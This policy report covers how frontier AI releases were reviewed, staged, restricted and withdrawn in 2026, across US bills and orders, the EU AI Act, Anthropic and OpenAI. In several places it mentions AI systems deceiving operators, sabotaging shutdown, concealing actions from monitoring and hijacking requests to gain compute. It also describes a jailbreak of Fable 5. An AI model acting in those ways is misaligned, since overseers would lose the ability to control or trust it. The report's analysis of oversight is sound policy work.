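| Standard | None defined | NSA's recommendations carried out | Foreseeable, imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1bn in damage | Present or impending risk of similar harm |
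| Burden of proof | None | Falls largely on the developer, which must carry out the recommendations | On Commerce | On Commerce, which needs "adequate evidence" |
| Deadline | None | 30 days, plus up to 30 | 72 hours for an evaluator's warning; none reported for the judge | Orders lapse after 45 days (provisional) or 90 days (final) |
| If nobody acts | Release | Release after the deadline | Release | Release |
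| Publication | None required | None reported | Developer's test findings | Final orders, with redactions |
| Appeal | None | None reported | Presumably to a higher court | Hearing, then the courts |
| Who pays the evaluator | Not specified | Government does the testing | Company | Company |

Under all four, a model reaches the public if no one objects, whereas a medicine stays off the market until a regulator approves it. The burden of proof matters so much because the evidence about frontier models is often inconclusive. If the government has to prove danger, most models whose safety is uncertain will be released, but most will be held back if the developer has to prove safety, because tests are better at revealing a dangerous ability than at ruling one out.

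The proposals can also be judged by the five features that make oversight public.

| Feature | White House accord | American AI Security Act | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a release | No | Yes, until the deadline | Yes | Yes, in emergencies |
| Known standard | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Access to evidence | No | Yes | Partly, through evaluators | Partly, through evaluators and reports |
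| Published reasons | No | None reported | Probably, in a court ruling | For final orders only |
| Means of challenge | No | None reported | For the developer | For the developer |

The American AI Security Act is strongest on evidence because officials would examine the model themselves. The FRONTIER Act gives Commerce no general power to demand a model and test it. The FRONTIER Act is stronger on reasons, but the Secretary would not have to publish a provisional order, so the public might not learn for weeks that a model had been suspended, although congressional committees would receive a copy of the order within three days.

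None of the proposals clearly lets people who would bear the risk challenge a decision to allow a release. Under the FRONTIER Act, members of the public could send Commerce a confidential report of a serious incident, but officials would not have to review it. A modest improvement would be to let outsiders with evidence of danger request an order and receive a written answer by a fixed date. Commerce could reject frivolous requests with a brief answer, as the bill already allows when a developer repeatedly asks it to lift an order.

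A better law would divide the work. A security agency could test models and report the results, a separate civilian agency could ask a judge to stop a release, and the judge could decide within days while a short provisional hold was in force. For open weights, the developer should have to make its case before publishing. This arrangement would be slower and more expensive than any of the four, so it would suit only the few models found dangerous in a first round of tests.

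### Experiments in public participation

Courts and agencies can apply a standard that the public had no part in setting. Three days after OpenAI's leaders called for democratic decisions on the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, the company's Democratic Inputs to AI programme offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in how to make such decisions. Nearly 1,000 applicants from 113 countries responded.

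One of the funded teams developed a method that is directly relevant to speed. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) asked Americans how an AI assistant should handle medical advice, vaccine information, and questions about wars. Participants answered online and voted on one another's answers. Software picked out statements that appealed to people who otherwise disagreed, and GPT-4 turned these into draft rules. Experts and members of the public then revised the rules before a final vote.

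The team ran the process once for each topic. Overall support for the resulting rules ranged from 75% to 81%, and support was at least 70% in every demographic group measured, including groups defined by political party. A round could take two weeks, involve more than 1,500 people and cost about $10,000. These results show that large groups can agree quickly on written guidance, but not that the guidance was wise. The method also searches for common ground, which makes agreement more likely.

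OpenAI reported on the grants in January 2024. The teams had found that participants' views could change often, even from day to day, and that people with limited access to digital technology were hard to recruit. The company set up a small team to continue the work. In August 2025, OpenAI compared the views of more than 1,000 people with its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which changes to make, adopting some and leaving out others.

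Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, went further in one respect by training a model on what the public wrote. Anthropic usually trains a model to judge its own answers by a "constitution", a list of written principles. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2023), about 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements of principle and cast 38,252 votes on them through Polis, an online platform that groups people by how they vote. The researchers turned the statements with broad support across the groups into a constitution.

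The public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and tended to describe good behaviour rather than bad behaviour to avoid. The researchers trained one small model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, but the public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. But the researchers had to merge and reword many statements, so some of the difference could reflect their choices.

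The experiment had a small effect on a product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights that came from this research, but it did not replace its own constitution with the public's.

Meta's community forums rely more on discussion. In December 2022, the company and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab asked more than 6,000 people from 32 countries how to deal with bullying in virtual reality. A second forum, in October 2023, brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots. Participants read balanced briefing material, talked in small online groups and questioned experts. They answered the same questionnaire before and after, so the organisers could see how opinions had changed.

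Majorities in all four countries accepted that a chatbot could use past conversations to improve its answers, and that it could seem human, provided users knew. Meta had chosen the topic and treated the findings as advice. A company can commission a forum on how friendly a chatbot should be while keeping questions with more at stake for the company, such as whether to launch it at all, off the agenda.

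Participants in these projects discussed how AI should behave once it was released. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta did not ask them whether a particular frontier model was safe enough to release. The experiments therefore support the idea that citizens can help set defaults, but provide only indirect evidence that they can help set bounds on catastrophic risk.

### What polls can and cannot settle

Opinion polls reach more people than forums, and their questions have dealt more directly with government control. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a 2026 Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65% of Americans (77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans) thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The Standard reports that three-quarters of respondents to a Reuters/Ipsos poll published on 22 September worried that AI companies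 had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

These majorities make it hard to argue that the public is content to leave safety to the companies. But someone who wants more regulation might favour audits, a government veto or protection for children, so the answers do not help a legislator choose between them. The earlier polls that found majority support for approval by a regulator addressed this choice more directly, but respondents did not have to say how long a delay they would accept or who should bear the cost.

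The midterm elections of November 2026 are even harder to interpret. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, according to Lau and colleagues. That question combined model safety with local complaints about large buildings and electricity bills, so some of these voters may have had no view on whether the NSA should test GPT-6 Astra.

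### Whether citizens could judge one release

The experiment by Konya and colleagues suggests that there may be time to consult the public about individual releases. Their process took two weeks, less than half of the 30 days that the NSA would have for its first review. This weakens the most common argument for having citizens set general limits in advance and leaving individual releases to experts, which is that an urgent decision leaves no time to consult anyone. Organisers would need time to write fair briefing material about a new model, but they could recruit and train a standing panel beforehand.

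Secrecy is a more serious obstacle. Evidence that a model can break into a power station may help attackers, so showing it to 1,500 people online would be unsafe. A panel of 12 to 20 citizens with security clearances could see more, but it would represent the population less well, and the clearance process might exclude people the authorities distrust. The panel would also depend on officials to explain evidence it could not discuss with anyone else.

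Citizens' lack of expertise also matters for some parts of the decision. Most cannot tell whether a simulated network resembles a real one, or whether a model cheated on a test. Juries do decide complicated cases after hearing experts disagree, but they usually have to establish what has already happened and apply a standard set by law, whereas a release panel would have to judge what might happen. The panel would do better if experts first gave a range for the probability of harm and it then considered whether that risk was acceptable.

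Setting bounds may not be easier for the public than judging one case, since people may agree on a general rule only because they imagine different examples. Almost everyone would say that a company should not release a model with an unacceptable risk of mass death, but they might disagree sharply once they learned that withholding it would delay a medical treatment. Deciding on a specific release makes people confront that trade-off, so some experience of real cases could help citizens write better general rules.

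Researchers could test this safely by giving several randomly selected panels the evidence that was available before a past release and asking each whether to allow it, restrict it or wait. If the panels reached similar decisions for similar reasons, the case for involving citizens in individual releases would be much stronger. If the decisions depended mainly on who wrote the briefing or chaired the discussion, it would be safer to limit citizens to setting and reviewing the standard.

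Until somebody runs such a test, citizens could most usefully decide how much risk to tolerate and whether doubt should lead to release or delay. The FRONTIER Act would give the public a limited role by requiring Commerce to invite comments before adopting its regulations. Companies and professional advocates usually have more time to write comments than anyone else, so the department could also convene a representative panel on the main choices and respond to its recommendations in writing. The panel could also meet each year to review officials' past decisions, including decisions not to act, since urgency would no longer be a reason to exclude it.

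## Setting conditions on release and withdrawing a system afterwards

Besides allowing or refusing a release, a developer or an authority can give access to only some users, switch off particular functions, and change the terms later. Anthropic and OpenAI both did this in 2026 with models that were unusually good at hacking.

### Forms of access

A developer has several options between giving access to a few trusted partners and releasing the model's weights openly. It can invite applications and admit anyone who passes checks on their identity and intended work. It can open the model to anyone with an account but use filters to block certain tasks, such as writing code for an attack. It can also give full access, without those filters.

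OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in stages in 2019. Its report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes publishing the smallest version in February and a larger one in May. OpenAI initially held back the largest because people might use it to write fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abuse. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the company hoped to gain time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It found minimal evidence of misuse and had published all four sizes within nine months. But OpenAI could not recall weights once it had published them, so evidence of harm could have stopped further releases but not reversed earlier ones.

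*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the releases of 2018 to 2022 on a scale with six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted on the developer's servers, available through an API, downloadable, and fully open. Systems nearer the open end are easier for outsiders to study but harder for the developer to control. Staged release fits awkwardly as a level because it is a way of moving along the scale. A developer can lose control of the pace of that movement. Stability AI planned to host its image generator, Stable Diffusion, before publishing the weights, but the weights leaked after 12 days.

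Anthropic and OpenAI now come closer to the approach Shevlane (2022) recommended in *Structured Access*, which lets people use a model as a tool without giving them enough information to copy or alter it. Some controls can be built into the model and others into the procedure for getting access. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to diagnose patients could screen applicants instead of removing medicine from the training data. Shevlane argued that publishing only part of a model's design is a poor substitute, because the information users need to do good with the model is usually enough to do harm. Critics object that structured access concentrates power in the developer. Shevlane replied that governments could regulate decisions about access, or developers could let someone else make them.

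### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic never offered Claude Mythos Preview to the general public. In early April 2026 it gave the model to roughly 50 organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 others without naming them. Participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in credits. It also promised to donate $4 million to open-source security groups, which often maintain widely used software with little money.

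Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. On 2 June the company announced that it would admit about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, from industries such as power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. The company chose organisations where an attack on their software could be catastrophic, and estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

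These results are good evidence that limited access can help defenders, but weaker evidence that it improves security, because the flaws still have to be repaired once they are found. Anthropic acknowledged that the bottleneck had moved to verifying, disclosing and patching flaws. A list of 10,000 serious flaws would also be very valuable to attackers who stole it before the flaws were patched.

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards good enough for a general release of such abilities, and that it knew of no other developer that did. Later that month it began selling Claude Fable 5 to the public with filters, but export controls then forced it to withdraw the model. The June announcement had not specified a test for the safeguards, so outsiders had no agreed way to judge whether the safeguards were ready.

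By late November Anthropic was selling two versions of the same underlying model, according to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5.2, whose safeguards block or limit work in risky areas, while vetted security teams and life scientists could apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. On a test of scientific research, the public version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, a difference that Anthropic attributes to tasks where the safeguards intervened. The safeguards therefore hindered ordinary researchers little on this test, though the scores don't measure how well they resist attackers.

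Customers of the restricted model must normally let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it can look for misuse, which is awkward for a security company with confidential clients. Anthropic is preparing a system that would monitor data stored in the customer's own infrastructure, and meanwhile some customers who already had an exemption can keep it. Mythos 5.2 also costs about a third as much as Mythos Preview, at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens.

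### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI opened GPT-6 Astra to the public much faster but held back its most dangerous functions. On 1 September it announced that a small group of testers, whom it declined to name, would get the advanced cyber functions first. It said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration" and could help defenders while reducing the potential for misuse, according to Fortune (2026). A spokesperson said that pauses and extra safety work had already delayed the release by some weeks.

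The general release of GPT-6 Astra began on 3 September. Organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme for cyber defenders got access first, and paying ChatGPT users and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI called Astra the most capable model it had broadly deployed.

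Daybreak has two levels. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* describes Daybreak Blue as offering general-purpose models with safeguards adjusted for defensive work, such as reviewing code and analysing malware. Daybreak Red offers models trained for cybersecurity, which approved users may use to check whether a flaw can be exploited. OpenAI considers each applicant's identity, trustworthiness and intended use, as well as the risks and whether the applicant can improve security for others.

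These checks are less reliable when a customer can pass the model on. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* limited an earlier scheme to approved staff and internal work, and ruled out third-party access. Daybreak later let some companies build the models into products and services for their own clients, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. More defenders benefit this way, but OpenAI depends partly on resellers to notice suspicious clients.

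AISI later got an unfiltered version of Astra to break into a simulated network, which supports OpenAI's decision to restrict the cyber functions separately. Any official approval of Astra would also have had to specify which filters applied and who could use it.

Releasing a system to selected organisations for a few days can reveal obvious faults, but not those that take longer to appear. Solaiman estimated that substantial research on a system's social effects takes weeks or months, and sometimes years. OpenAI and outside testers had examined Astra before September, so the first stage was not the only check, but it was too short to provide much new evidence for deciding on the next stage.

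### What to require at each step

A staged release protects people only if the developer can fail to qualify for the next stage. "The right calibration" is not a condition that an outsider can check. An authority could instead set a published test for each step, as in this example:

| Step | Evidence needed first | Monitoring during the step | Withdrawal to rehearse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted partners | Tests for dangerous abilities; a check of each partner's security | All use of the model | Cutting off one partner |
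| Verified users | No unresolved serious incident among partners | Use by account, including signs that people share accounts | Cutting off a group of users |
| Public access, some functions blocked | Experts fail to defeat the filters in a set number of hours | Attempts to defeat the filters; unexpected uses | Moving every customer to an older model |
| Full access | The blocked functions no longer add serious danger, for example because defenders have fixed the relevant flaws | Harm to outsiders as well as users | Restoring the filters quickly |
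| Open weights | The model remains acceptably safe after testers retrain it to remove its limits | Public reports only | None is possible |

Developers have to report incidents before the authority makes its next decision. A 15-day deadline, like California's, would be too long for a first stage that lasts a week. The authority could require a preliminary report within a day and forbid the developer from widening access until it has explained any serious incident. People outside the programme need warnings too. Lehane supports a duty to give prompt written notice to any organisation whose security a model breaches during development or evaluation, if the model materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. The same duty would make sense after release.

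Monitoring gets harder once customers use a model to run their own agents. In September, Representatives Gottheimer and Lawler announced a Stop Rogue AI Act that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology develop ways to track agents and verify who built them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

The choice of early users also affects what people learn about a system. A developer may prefer friendly partners, and an auditor who fears losing access may soften a report. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* therefore proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access. For a model like Mythos Preview, such a board could also decide whether a small water company should get access before a large bank. The board would need technical help from the developer, but the developer's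 commercial interests would have less influence on who gets access.

### What withdrawal means for customers

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) sets out what a developer can do when a released model proves dangerous: block particular users, limit how often people use the model, disable functions, forbid certain uses, or shut the model down. Blocking one account may be enough when one customer misuses a model, but restricting access to trusted users will not solve the problem if the model itself starts deceiving its operators.

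Withdrawing a new model is fairly easy. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within 16 hours of its release, and in 2022 Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days. As O'Brien and colleagues point out, few businesses could have come to depend on either in that time. Withdrawing an established model could break customers' products and, in some industries, cost lives. Customers may also move to a less careful competitor, which gives the developer a reason to delay.

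Customers with critical services need a fallback before they start relying on a model, in case it is withdrawn. The fallback could be ordinary software, an older model that lacks the same fault, or a human operator if the customer still employs someone who knows the work. The developer could also keep the model running for a short list of essential users, but O'Brien and colleagues describe a scenario in which attackers could hack into those users' accounts.

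Many service contracts also promise that a system will be available for a minimum share of the time, which could pressure a developer to restore a dangerous model. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions for emergencies and clear refund terms, so that the cost does not deter a withdrawal. Developers should warn safety-critical customers first, then other businesses and individual subscribers. Large customers can also demand such terms. In September, for example, Oregon's governor ordered the state to develop safeguards for buying AI, including considering a "kill switch" for certain systems, MeriTalk reports.

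Someone must also have the authority to shut a model down at night. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a model hijacks other customers' requests to gain computing power, and the security team shuts it down at 5 a.m. without waking the chief executive, as the response plan allows. A developer should rehearse such a shutdown, including with its cloud partners. Anthropic offered Mythos Preview through its own API and through services run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so a complete shutdown would have required cutting off access on all four.

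After a withdrawal, the developer should have to show that it has fixed the cause before restoring access. O'Brien and colleagues say outside auditors and testers should ideally check the repair. An outside check is a sensible minimum, because the company loses money every day the model is unavailable.

### Powers to act after release

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, and it can evaluate a model through an API or its source code, either itself or by appointing independent experts. Under Article 93, it can then ask the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

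Article 93 of the EU AI Act sets a vaguer standard for withdrawing a model than for reducing its risks, even though withdrawal is the stronger measure. The Commission can demand measures to reduce a risk only after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", but the only stated condition for demanding withdrawal is that it be "necessary and appropriate". The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems but not for models, so it is unclear what recalling a model would involve, particularly when other companies have built it into their products.

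The United States has no equivalent law. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would give the Secretary of Homeland Security shutdown powers. It was still in a House committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. In the Senate, Rand Paul blocked a separate kill-switch bill from fellow Republican John Kennedy, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

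The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a system, cut off its users or suspend particular accounts. After a serious incident, the Secretary could order any of these steps, in proportion to the danger. The company would also have to preserve the model's weights and records for investigators, and tell users how the order affects them.

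| | European Commission | AI Kill Switch Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Covers | General-purpose models on the EU market, wherever the developer is based | Systems that cost over $100m in computing to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500m from them in the previous year |
| When it applies | When the Commission considers a measure necessary and appropriate | After a "covered incident" |
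| Strongest measure | Withdrawal or recall from the EU market | Complete shutdown |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | $20m a day for defying an order; $2m a day for other violations |
| Challenge | EU Court of Justice can review fines | Reconsideration by the Secretary, then a federal appeals court |

The American penalty would put more pressure on a company that refused to obey. For a company with $40 billion in annual turnover, the European maximum would be $1.2 billion, and the American penalty would exceed that after 60 days.

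The bill's definition of a covered incident includes loss of control, sabotage of a shutdown, and unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes $100 million in damage. It is too narrow because it leaves out the discovery that a model on sale could help someone build a biological weapon. The Secretary would have to wait for an incident, whereas the Commission could act on the risk. The definition is also very broad in another way, because it covers any case in which a system conceals an action from monitoring, however trivial the action. The proportionality requirement should prevent a shutdown over something minor, but a hostile official could use the definition to try to justify one.

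A company would have 48 hours to ask for reconsideration and would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. These terms are reasonable in an emergency, but the bill sets no date on which an order expires. The Secretary would have to explain each order to Congress, but not to the public.

The bill might not have applied to the July attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing" and covers only systems that a company offers to others, while the model behind the attack was unreleased. The testing exclusion arguably would not apply, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and agents that have broken into another company are no longer in one. But the bill does not define "structured testing" more generally, and the attack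 could still be excluded because the model was unreleased. Congress could fix both problems by covering any system that acts outside its test environment.

### Open weights

None of these powers can recall published weights. O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework because the restrictions they discuss would be largely unenforceable. The Commission could order a developer to stop distributing a model in the EU, and websites and cloud companies might remove their copies, but people who had already downloaded it could keep using it and pass it on.

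Removing copies from the main websites can still have some effect. As Solaiman notes, ordinary personal computers are unlikely to run very large models, so many users need to rent hardware. If large cloud companies refused to host a dangerous model, a casual user might give up, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could still run it on its own computers.

The AI Kill Switch Act would do even less about open weights, because it covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar and earn at least $500 million from it. A company that only published weights would probably not be covered. A large cloud company that sold access to someone else's open model might be, so the shutdown power could apply to some copies of the model but not to its original publisher.

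The decision to publish a model's weights therefore needs more evidence than any earlier step. The developer could first offer the model as a hosted service for several months and let outside experts try to remove its safeguards by retraining it. The developer would have to guard the weights during that time, because they can leak, as Stable Diffusion's did. Lehane warns against turning rules for frontier models into a general policy on open weights, since most open models compete on cost, control and speed. A rule that covered only models with dangerous abilities would meet that concern, because it would exempt the great majority of open models.

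### How much time a withheld release buys

Withholding a model from the public delays access to a dangerous ability only until someone else releases a model that has it. Open-weight models trail the best closed models by about four months overall. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for two Chinese models on cyber tasks.

Suppose a developer delays a model's release by a year, but an open-weight equivalent appears after four months. The delay keeps that level of capability from attackers for only those four months. For the other eight, attackers can use the open model while many defenders still can't use the closed one. An authority should therefore review any restriction after about four months, and sooner if a comparable open model appears.

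An authority that learned about models earlier would have more time before open-weight equivalents appeared. If METR's two-month gap between internal and public models can be added to the lag between public and open-weight models, an open-weight equivalent would arrive about six months after a company began using a model internally, or six to nine months for cyber abilities.

These figures are rough. They measure the gap behind models that developers released, and the gap behind a withheld model might be longer because rivals could not train their own models on its answers. Other developers of closed models may catch up within weeks. A rival's hosted model would undermine the delay less if its filters worked, but would end the delay early if they failed.

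A gap of four to seven months from early April would put an open equivalent of Mythos Preview between early August and early November 2026. Anthropic expected more time, predicting on 2 June that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. It warned that they could release them without safeguards. Mythos Preview may have been an unusually large advance, in which case it would take longer to match than the average gap suggests.

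Four months is a useful amount of time for repairing software. The Glasswing partners found their first 10,000 serious flaws in two months, so the limit is how quickly people can write, test and install repairs. A company can update its own website in a day, but a hospital may have to wait until it can safely take a machine out of use. The developer and the authority should therefore judge a restricted release by the number of flaws repaired on systems in use, rather than the number found.

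Delaying a release helps less against biological weapons, because human bodies can't be patched like software. A government could use a few months to tighten checks on companies that make DNA to order. A California bill, AB 1864, would require these companies to follow federal screening standards, according to Lehane. But stockpiling treatments or developing a vaccine would usually take longer than four months. A short delay is therefore a weak substitute for keeping a model's dangerous biological functions blocked.

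### Releases from other countries

A national authority can delay releases by its own country's developers but not by foreign ones. American officials have been considering whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models such as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to an article from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. A ban could keep such a model out of government offices and large American companies, which might be worthwhile if the model contained hidden flaws. But the ban would not stop an attacker abroad from using the model against an American hospital, and it could deprive the hospital's engineers of a useful tool.

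The EU can impose conditions on foreign developers because they want to sell to its large market. It has little leverage over a developer that publishes weights for free and has no European business to lose. China's 2023 measures leave a similar gap, since they do not cover the publication of weights as such.

Governments could close part of this gap by agreeing on rules for publishing the weights of models above a given level of danger. Such an agreement would need the compatible international standards that Lehane wants for measuring capabilities and managing risk. Until governments reach one, an authority that restricts a domestic model should watch foreign releases and be ready to give defenders wider access to the model as soon as an equivalent appears abroad.

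## How releases were controlled in the United States in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to delay the public launch of another, although Congress had passed no law on releasing AI. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that made government review of new models voluntary.

### From the May draft to the June order

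Government testers already had access to some unreleased models. The Commerce Department's CAISI and its predecessor had tested models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, according to *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, an article on the legal site Lawfare (Tillipman, 2026). In early May 2026 the department announced that Google, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and CAISI reported more than 40 assessments. A civilian standards agency ran the tests under public agreements, but those agreements gave it no power to stop a release.

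The hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April, led the White House to consider going further. A draft executive order would have given the government access to the strongest models for up to 90 days. The White House invited technology executives to a signing ceremony in May, then cancelled it a few hours beforehand, reportedly because of calls from David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, and other technology leaders. The most prominent objection was that the order would slow American developers in their race with China. Tillipman thinks the narrower concern that a voluntary review could become a licensing system mattered more legally.

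Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a version with 30 days instead of 90 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave officials 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and to design, with developers, a voluntary framework for giving the government access to new models. The director of the NSA would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

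The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement. This clause limits only what officials can do under that section. Another clause preserves the powers that agencies already have under other laws, including the power to control exports.

### What the 30 days cover

The order's 30-day review period comes before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", as Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* points out. Public release is a later step, and the order sets no date for it. *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), from the International Center for Law & Economics, a research group, instead describes the order as providing, roughly, for a 30-day review before public release.

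| Step | Who decides | Time limit in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Designating a model as covered | NSA director, after consulting other officials | None |
| Government access | Developer, which may decline | Up to 30 days before partners get the model |
| Choosing trusted partners | Developer and government together | None |
| Ending partner-only access | Not specified | None |
| Public release | Not specified | None |

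If the NSA took 20 days to designate a model and the government then used its full 30 days, partners would get the model on day 50. The public might get it weeks or years later, or never. The developer could legally release it to everyone on day 51, because the missing end date does not give officials the power to hold a model back. But a developer that wants the government's goodwill has no date after which it can assume that officials are satisfied.

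The order does not define "trusted partner" either. If outside safety testers count as partners, they would have to wait for the government to finish, leaving them less time to find faults before launch.

In July the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), written for members of Congress, listed other possible gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, or the review might be too short to find the risks. Storing sensitive details about models on federal computer systems would also give attackers a new target.

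The scheme covers almost no internal use. A developer may ask the government about a model still under development, but the order's timetable depends on a planned release to partners. No release was planned for the research model behind the July attack on Hugging Face, so even a fully cooperative developer would have had no reason to start the 30-day period.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

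Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order and well before the framework was due. By Thursday, Andy Jassy, chief executive of Amazon, had told the White House that users might be able to bypass the model's safeguards. Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, was responding to the administration's request for feedback, according to *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026), a Politico report that relies on unnamed officials. Senior officials, including the Treasury secretary and the White House chief of staff, met on Friday. Over about 24 hours, the administration tried to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily.

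The Commerce Department then used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology. Anthropic received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive barred every foreign national from using Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company disabled both models for all customers late that evening, Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented and reported that a US official had confirmed Commerce sent it.

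Anthropic and the administration gave different accounts of the danger. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. The company added that the US government and AISI had taken part in thousands of hours of testing before the launch, and that nobody had found a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks.

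A senior official blamed Anthropic's response to the vulnerabilities, claiming that its "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business).

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the problem, and outsiders could not fully check either account. But AISI had reported finding vulnerabilities in every system it tested, which supports Anthropic's wider point that withdrawing models over any jailbreak would keep every frontier model off the market. The government needed a standard for how serious a jailbreak had to be to justify withdrawal, but it did not publish one.

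In late June the government allowed a partial return of Mythos 5, Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reported. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*. Fable 5 was due to return worldwide the next day. The German broadcaster DW reported that Anthropic would also cooperate with the government on an AI protocol.

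Lutnick wrote that officials had spent two weeks working with the company to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026). Among researchers, alignment usually means that a model behaves as people intend, which a developer can at least try to test. Alignment with a country's interests could mean resistance to foreign hackers or almost anything else an administration wanted.

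The controls lasted 18 days, more than a third of a leading model's typical time at the top.

### The delayed launch of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been among the first to welcome the June order. Within days it promised to give the government early access (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*), and Altman wrote that the order "gets the balance right" (Tillipman).

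On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still unavailable, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of trusted partners. The company said that it had described the models to the government beforehand, that officials had asked for a limited launch, and that it had told them who the partners were. Altman called this "bad news", because OpenAI had planned to open the model to everyone that day. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes both statements and an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

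The limited stage therefore lasted at least 12 days. It happened before the framework existed, and no legal order required it. OpenAI could have refused, but the government had just forced a competitor to withdraw its best models.

The delay may still have been useful because trusted partners could test GPT-5.6 on their own systems and repair some flaws before criminals got access, much as the Glasswing partners did with Mythos Preview. The GPT-5.6 partners may not have done so during those 12 days. To justify the delay, the government could have published what they found.

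### An unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework by the 1 August deadline but kept it secret. On 3 August the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). An official had confirmed only that it was final (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*).

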